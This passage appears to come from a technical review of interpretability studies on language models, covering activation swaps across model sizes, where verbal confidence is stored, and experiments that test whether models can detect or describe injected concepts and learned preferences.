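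Llama's arithmetic provides another example. When the correct answer is 127, the wrong value 137 has the right last digit and 138 doesn't, so checking the last digit is a quick way to reject some errors. Kawada and Kellis could tell with 84 percent accuracy from Llama's activations which kind of value the prompt had shown. But Llama didn't use this distinction, since pushing its activations along the direction that separates the two kinds hardly changed its decisions. In Gemma-4-E4B, the accuracy was lower, at 75 percent, but pushing along the corresponding direction raised acceptance from 0.370 to 0.530.

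A small model can evidently follow a swap to a new answer on easy questions if the edit is in the right place. Swaps on Gemma-3-4B had success rates of 92 and 98 percent, compared with 70 percent for Sonnet's two-hop swaps, although the Gemma questions were only about capitals and the edits were four times the usual strength. In a small pilot on Gemma-3-1B, J-lens swaps succeeded in 90 percent of country-to-capital trials, compared with 73 percent on Gemma-3-4B.

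Changing the word a model is about to say requires a different edit. Zahedi and colleagues tested one by adding a word's direction to the vector at the last token, scaled to match the vector's length. With logit-lens directions, the word became the top prediction in at least 90 percent of trials from layers 6 to 8 onward. J-lens directions reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onward, depending on the task.

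In Gemma's early and middle layers, even a very large push along a word's J-lens vector rarely made the model say the word. This weakens the objection that J-lens vectors pass a naming test simply because of their definition. However, the push affected only one position at one layer, unlike the naming swaps on Claude.

### Whole vectors at three model sizes

Late edits can have the opposite result if they replace the whole vector at the position where researchers read the output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They used pairs of sentences in which the same word has different meanings, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

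They copied the whole vector at "bank" from one sentence to the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched the ten for the sentence that supplied the vector. An overlap of 1 means all ten matched. The ranges below cover copies in both directions between words with unrelated meanings.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
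| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device, gave similar results, with an overlap of 0.93 to 0.97 in late layers.

The early figures probably reflect almost no effect. Scott and colleagues had kept only pairs whose predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before any edit, so one might see an overlap of 0.3 even if the copy did nothing. After an early copy, later layers can still recover the original meaning from "steep" or "local" in the unedited part of the sentence.

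The late figures are close to 1 at every model size because the final vector at a position determines the logits there, and after a late copy the model has little or nothing left to compute. The researchers must have read the predictions at the ambiguous word itself, because a copy in the last layer can't affect any later token. Late copies at the token "Russia" failed for the same reason, since the model gives its answer at a later token.

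Scott and colleagues take the late results as causal evidence that these vectors determine the output, even though the vectors for the two meanings are closer together by then. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance between the two meanings (0 when vectors point in the same direction) falls from 0.215 in the middle layers to 0.167 in the late layers. The copies show that this smaller difference is enough to separate the predictions. But they can't show that a late vector contains a meaning as well as a prediction, because a copy replaces both.

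These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. Overlap in the middle layers is lower in the larger models, but the researchers chose the layer groups based on earlier results. The middle group covers about a third of the layers in Llama and half of them in Qwen. Each model also had its own set of sentence pairs, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of scale from those of architecture.

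### Telling a wrong component from a wrong layer

When a swap fails, copying the whole vector at the same token and layer can help show why. If the copy changes the answer, the vector held the relevant information, and the swap moved the wrong component or too little of the right one. If the copy fails too, the layer or token is probably wrong, although the model may also store the information elsewhere.

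If the edit may have targeted the wrong component, the next step is to copy the J-space part and the remainder separately, first at their natural sizes and then at equal sizes. If only the natural-sized J-space part fails, the edit was too weak. If the J-space part fails at both sizes while the remainder works, the relevant information lies outside the J-lens directions. Each edit needs a random edit of the same size for comparison, because random edits removed up to 11 of the 28 adopted values in Llama. An easier check is whether the lens ranks the source word highly at the token to be edited. A low rank predicts failure, but an edit can still fail when the rank is high, as it did at the last token of the Dallas prompt.

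If the swap may have been made at the wrong layer, researchers can repeat the copy at every layer, separately at the token that introduces the concept and at the token where the model answers. The information moves between the tokens around the depth where copying at the first token stops working and copying at the second starts to work. The concept should be swapped before that point. If neither copy works alone around that depth, copying at both tokens together would show whether the information is divided between them.

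The category-naming test is harder to check because the prompt never mentions Canada, so there is no country token to copy. That leaves the last token, and copying its whole vector is informative only in layers well before the output.

The same check could help explain the 22 failed two-hop swaps on GPT-2. Researchers could replace the whole vector at the word that implies the concept with the corresponding vector from a matching prompt about another concept. If the answer then changed, GPT-2 would be using information that the J-lens swap had missed.

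## Reports on the model's own state: swapped confidence and injected concepts

Copying a whole vector can also help show where a model's statements about itself come from. A model's statement that it is "almost certain" of an answer may depend on an internal estimate that the answer is right, or may only repeat how people talk about easy questions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a self-report introspection: the report must be accurate, and the process it describes must cause it. A swap tests the second condition because it changes the internal state but not the text.

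### Confidence stored at a line break

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran such a swap on three open models: Gemma 3 27B, the 24-billion-parameter reasoning model Magistral Small, and Qwen 2.5 7B, the only small one. They showed each model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct, using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each class begins with a different token, so the first token identifies the rating.

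The confidence swap replaced the vector at the newline right after the answer. The prompt mentions confidence only after that point, so the vector can hardly contain a plan to say "Almost certain". The main doubt about the naming swap, that it may only make the word "Brazil" more likely, therefore doesn't apply here.

The researchers take a case where Gemma rated its answer highly and replace the newline vector at a single layer with the vector from a different question, where the rating was low. The rating falls, even though the question and answer in the prompt stay the same. The reverse swap raises a low rating. Both effects are largest at layer 26 of 62.

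Any vector from another question might disturb the rating, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped vectors between trials with similar ratings as a control. They gave the same 400 high-confidence trials vectors from low-rated trials and, separately, from other high-rated trials, and did the equivalent for low-confidence trials. They also matched the trials for question and answer length. If the newline held only the content of the answer, vectors from high-rated and low-rated trials should disturb the rating by a similar amount. Instead, swaps between confidence levels moved ratings in the expected direction, and by more than the control swaps did.

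The effect also depends on the token position. The same swaps had no effect at the token after the newline. Swaps at the last token of the prompt worked in later layers, but this result is less informative because copying at that position in a late layer largely determines the output.

High-rated and low-rated questions probably differ in other ways too, such as how often the model gets them right. Another experiment partly addresses this by using only questions that the model had answered correctly. The researchers averaged the vectors from very confident trials and subtracted the average from very unconfident ones. Adding this difference at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The vector might still encode how familiar the topic is, which later layers turn into a rating, though an estimate based on familiarity could reasonably count as a kind of confidence.

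Kumaran and colleagues show the size of the swap's effect only in plots, but they give figures for a related experiment. When they replaced the answer's tokens with an average, Gemma's high ratings dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original newline vector at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the vector at the next token recovered none (−1.4 percent). The newline vector at that single layer therefore carries a substantial part of what the rating depends on, but far from all of it.

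The swap also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, so a self-report can follow a swapped state in a small model. The size of the shift is hard to compare with Gemma's, because Qwen's high and low trials came from the "Likely" and "Unlikely" classes, whose midpoints are only 0.3 apart. Gemma's came from the top three and bottom three classes, so a complete transfer would move the rating by 0.5 to 0.9. On Magistral, the swap worked mainly when it raised a low rating, perhaps because about 92 percent of the model's ratings were "Almost certain".

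### What the stated confidence describes

Two further experiments test whether the model evaluates its answer only when asked. Using a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the newline after the answer in a band of layers. This changed up to about 21 percent of Gemma's ratings. Stopping the last token from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10 percent, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Apparently, the model mostly retrieves an evaluation it made just after the answer.

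That evaluation reflects more than the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline vector at layer 40 explained a further 38 percent. Edits at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, didn't affect the rating.

The ratings are only moderately accurate. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, Gemma rates the correct one higher about 71 percent of the time and Qwen about 65 percent (counting ties as half), compared with 50 percent for guessing. A swap should make the ratings less accurate, because the model then applies one question's confidence to another question's answer. But the ratings still follow the state the researchers inserted, so a report can meet Atkinson and colleagues' causal condition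 without being accurate.

Reporting confidence is closer to a self-report than naming a country is. But the model is asked how likely the answer is to be correct, and it could judge that without representing the confidence as its own. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

### Naming lightning only when asked

In the injected-thought test, which Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model has to describe its state explicitly. Before injecting anything, they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" also ranked high in the J-lens at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that the answer came from that position.

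*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether a model can report an injected concept by adding a single J-lens vector, such as the one for lightning, at every token of the user's message. The model named the injected concept in most trials, and the paper plots the effect for 100 concepts at increasing injection strengths. The J-space part of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as often as the pure J-lens vector.

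As a position control, they also checked the model's predictions at all the other tokens in the reply. "Lightning" became likely only where the reply named the thought, so the injected concept affects the output only in a suitable context rather than constantly pushing it towards the word.

The position control can't show that the context has to be introspective. An opening quotation mark after talk of a thought calls for a noun, and the model may fill in whichever concept is most active. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this shortcut causal bypassing, where the injection causes the right answer without the model having to detect anything. One could test for it by injecting the concept of lightning and asking for a random word. If "lightning" came up just as often, the original result would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

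The "elephant" reply also shows a problem with prompts that already include a claim of detection. The model named a thought when there was none to detect, so naming the correct thought after an injection doesn't show that the model noticed the injection.

### A signal that the answers hide

Small open models usually deny that they detect anything, so Vogel looked at output probabilities instead in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a December 2025 post on Vogel's blog, vgel.me. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is small only compared with Claude. Vogel added a "cat" vector to the middle layers while the model read an explanation of the experiment and a short prepared reply, then removed it before asking about an injected thought. The model could therefore detect the vector only through what it had stored about the earlier tokens.

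The model still answered no, but the probability of "yes" rose from 0.150 to 0.522 percent. Vogel then added a passage explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Anthropic's introspection study. With this longer prompt, the same injection raised "yes" from 0.757 to 53 percent. Filler text of the same length raised it to only 4 percent, and a prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection raised it to 22 percent. Vogel also applied the logit lens to the later layers and found that the last two strongly suppressed "yes", which fits the idea that the model has a signal its answers don't show.

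Two other studies cover smaller models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a revision of their December 2025 preprint *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three tasks. *Introspection via localization*, a forum post, tested many open models with up to 32 billion parameters by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking each model which sentence it was. The table gives the best results, so typical settings did worse.

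| Study | Model | Task | Best result | Chance or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vgel.me | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Say whether there was an injection | 53% "yes" for "cat", 20% for "bread" | 0.8% "yes" without an injection |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Say whether there was an injection | 97% | 50% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Pick the injected sentence out of ten | 88% | 10% |
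| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Pick the sentence with the stronger injection out of two | 83% | 50% |
| *Introspection via localization* | Gemma 3 27B | Pick the injected sentence out of five | 98% | 20% |

### Detection or a general push towards "yes"

The 97 percent on Llama is not evidence of detection. Hahami and colleagues made the same injections before questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For each question they measured

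L = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

and compared it with L in a run without an injection. At the strongest setting, the injection raised L by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. Llama was leaning towards "yes" whatever the question.

L for the detection question was −3.96 without an injection, and the increase of 3.19 brought it to −0.77, so on average the model still favoured "no". The 97 percent comes from counting any rise in L above its starting value as a detection.

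*Introspection or confusion?*, another forum post, makes the same objection using Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and smaller Qwen and Llama models. As the injection became stronger, "yes" became more likely relative to "no", both when the prompt asked about injected thoughts and when it asked whether the model believed that 1 + 1 = 3. The post's explanation is that L averages around zero, so almost any disturbance pulls a very negative L back towards zero. This can't fully explain the results, because in Llama injections from layer 8 onwards moved L slightly further towards "no" on average. *Introspection or entropy?* also reports a higher logit for "yes" on unrelated questions in open models, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) doesn't use yes/no detection for small models for this reason.

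Comparing final answers isn't enough to rule out this bias. At one injection strength, Mistral said "yes" to the injection question and "no" to 1 + 1 = 3. The control question could have started further from "yes" and needed a stronger injection to change the answer, so this difference doesn't establish detection. The same objection applies to a control from Anthropic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions after injections into Claude Opus 4.1. That is reassuring, but the injections could have shifted the logits too little to change the answers.

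Vogel's control has a similar weakness. With the longer prompt, "yes" on the control questions rose only from 0.001 to 0.005 percent, but that is a shift of about 1.6 in log-odds, more than the 1.25 for the injection question with the short prompt. The hint of introspection with the short prompt could therefore be a general bias toward "yes". With the longer prompt, "yes" on the injection question rose to 53 percent, a shift of 5.0. This is about three times the control's shift, so bias of that size can't explain it. The control figure is rough because it comes from rounded averages over several questions.

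A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* tested other concepts on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. For "sandwich", answers to the injection question moved towards "yes" well before answers to the control did, while for "water" the two moved much more closely together. The two separated in more cases in the larger model. Averaging over concepts could hide this difference, and using a single well-chosen example could exaggerate it.

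*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models detect injections at moderate rates with no false positives. The lack of false positives doesn't by itself rule out the suspected bias, which would appear only when there is an injection. But the paper also presents evidence that a simple linear association between the injected vectors and directions promoting "yes" can't explain detection.

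### Asking where the injection is

The localization tasks avoid the problem because a preference for "yes" doesn't favour any sentence number. In both studies, the reply already claims a detection and stops just before the number. Each sentence in a set receives the same injection in turn, so a model that always chose sentence 3 would be wrong most of the time. The task of comparing two injections' strengths has similar protection because Hahami and colleagues swapped the stronger and weaker injections between the sentences.

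Success on five sentences appeared at around 1 billion parameters and rose steadily with size. This trend is clearer than any size trend in the swap experiments. However, the comparison used the same relative depth and nominal strength for every model, which may suit some models better than others.

Llama could locate injections only when they came early. The 88 percent accuracy was for injections at layer 2, and accuracy fell to chance or below for injections from layer 11 onward. One layer after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. In a version with five sentences, the correct number led in 28 percent of cases at layer 4 and in 72 percent by layer 20. A late injection leaves too few layers for this, much as the swaps on Gemma-3-4B failed when made after the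 handoff.

Even so, locating a disturbance might not require sensing an "injected thought". A commenter ran the five-sentence test on Qwen 2.5 14B and asked which sentence was the most abstract. The model picked the injected sentence at least as often as when the question was about injections. Many of the vectors moved from a specific word to a general one, such as from "dog" to "animal", so they may have made the sentences seem more abstract. When the post's author asked which sentence the model preferred, it picked the injected one only about as often as chance.

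The model therefore doesn't name the injected sentence in answer to every question, but it may do so whenever the question asks for something that stands out. An injection in the first few layers is also hard to distinguish from a change in the text, because the later layers receive much the same input as they would from a strange sentence. The model can report that the sentence is odd, and this report depends on its activations, as any report about a sentence does.

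### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Detecting or locating an injection is also easier than naming it. Vogel's model gave "cat" a probability of at most about 0.5 percent, even when its reply already included a claim of detection and a request for the content. The follow-up paper, *Latent Introspection* (2026), again used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as its main model. That model could pick the injected concept from a list, according to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary by the paper's authors.

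*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two very large open models could detect an injection but made up which concept it was. This study sorts positive answers into those that name the right concept, those that name a wrong one and those that name none. A wrong name counts as a detection but would fail the lightning test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that identifying the concept relied on later layers and largely different mechanisms than detecting it, which may explain why a model can detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

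Larger models don't always succeed at detecting injected concepts. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a null result on a model about fifty times as large as Llama-3.1-8B. Its author suspects that the difference from Claude comes from how Anthropic trains Claude's assistant character. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that base models lack the detection circuit, and that suppressing the directions behind refusals improved detection by 53 percent. Training therefore seems to affect both whether a model can detect an injected concept and how readily it reports one.

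### Examples that mislead the report

Prompts can also change self-reports in ways that have little to do with the internal state. *Latent Introspection* found that explanations that got the mechanism wrong, and even poetic talk of resonance and echoes, increased the shift towards "yes" about as much as an accurate explanation did. The prompt may bring out a real signal, but the model evidently doesn't need a correct account of its own workings for the prompt to have this effect.

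*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, tests how strongly examples in the prompt influence a model's reports. The researchers built vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first recorded how each model answered questions while they steered it with one vector. They then asked the unsteered model what it would say under, for example, the joy vector, and gave it examples of answers produced under the anger vector.

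The score is the report's word overlap with the misleading emotion's answers minus its overlap with the named emotion's answers. A positive score means the report overlaps more with the misleading emotion's answers. Each figure is an average over 240 cases, and prompts that include examples have four.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
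| From the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The examples moved the reports of all three models towards the wrong emotion, although the named intervention was the same in both rows. The effect was close to zero when the researchers had the model first state correctly which emotion the examples came from. A false statement about the examples' origin clearly shifted the reports of Gemma and Llama, but not those of Qwen.

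The shifts are modest compared with the scores of −0.75 to −0.96 for answers given under the named emotion's own steering. But even without examples, the scores are very close to zero, so the reports resembled the right emotion's answers barely more than the wrong one's. The model may have had little self-knowledge for the examples to override, although word overlap would miss a correct prediction phrased in different words.

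The model was also never in the state it described while writing the reports, so the experiment tests whether a model can predict its behaviour under a hypothetical intervention rather than whether it can detect a vector that is present. Repeating the test with the vector still active would show whether misleading examples can outweigh a real internal signal.

### When a model can describe preferences it has learned

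Training can also create an internal state for a model to report. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might be Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine based on five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers randomly set how much each attribute mattered to each character and never stated these preferences, so the models could learn them only from examples of the characters' choices.

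They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, to give each attribute a numerical weight, and measured faithfulness as the correlation between these stated weights and the weights implied by the model's choices. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the weights implied by their choices and the intended ones. But in this comparison only the 32-billion-parameter model began to describe its preferences faithfully. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between stated and implied weights, so their descriptions tended to contradict their choices.

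Faithful reports can appear long after the behaviour they describe. In another training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, the quality of its choices rose only from 0.82 to 0.92 between steps 1,000 and 3,000, while faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83, even though the training included no self-reports. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier. This suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them.

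They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from where training had stored the information, rather than only from the model's size. Nobody has shown that this works in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

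For 32 pairs of models that all chose well but differed in faithfulness, Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, as one would expect if faithful models use the same information to report as to choose. But all the faithful models were built on the late version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the unfaithful ones on the early version, so some other difference between the versions could contribute to the gap.

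It is also unclear whether these reports are about the model. The prompt asks for the preferences that Gregor Samsa would have, so the model could be recalling what it has learned about a character without examining how it makes choices. If it used one stored set of preferences both to choose and to describe, the similarity measure would not distinguish this from self-examination.
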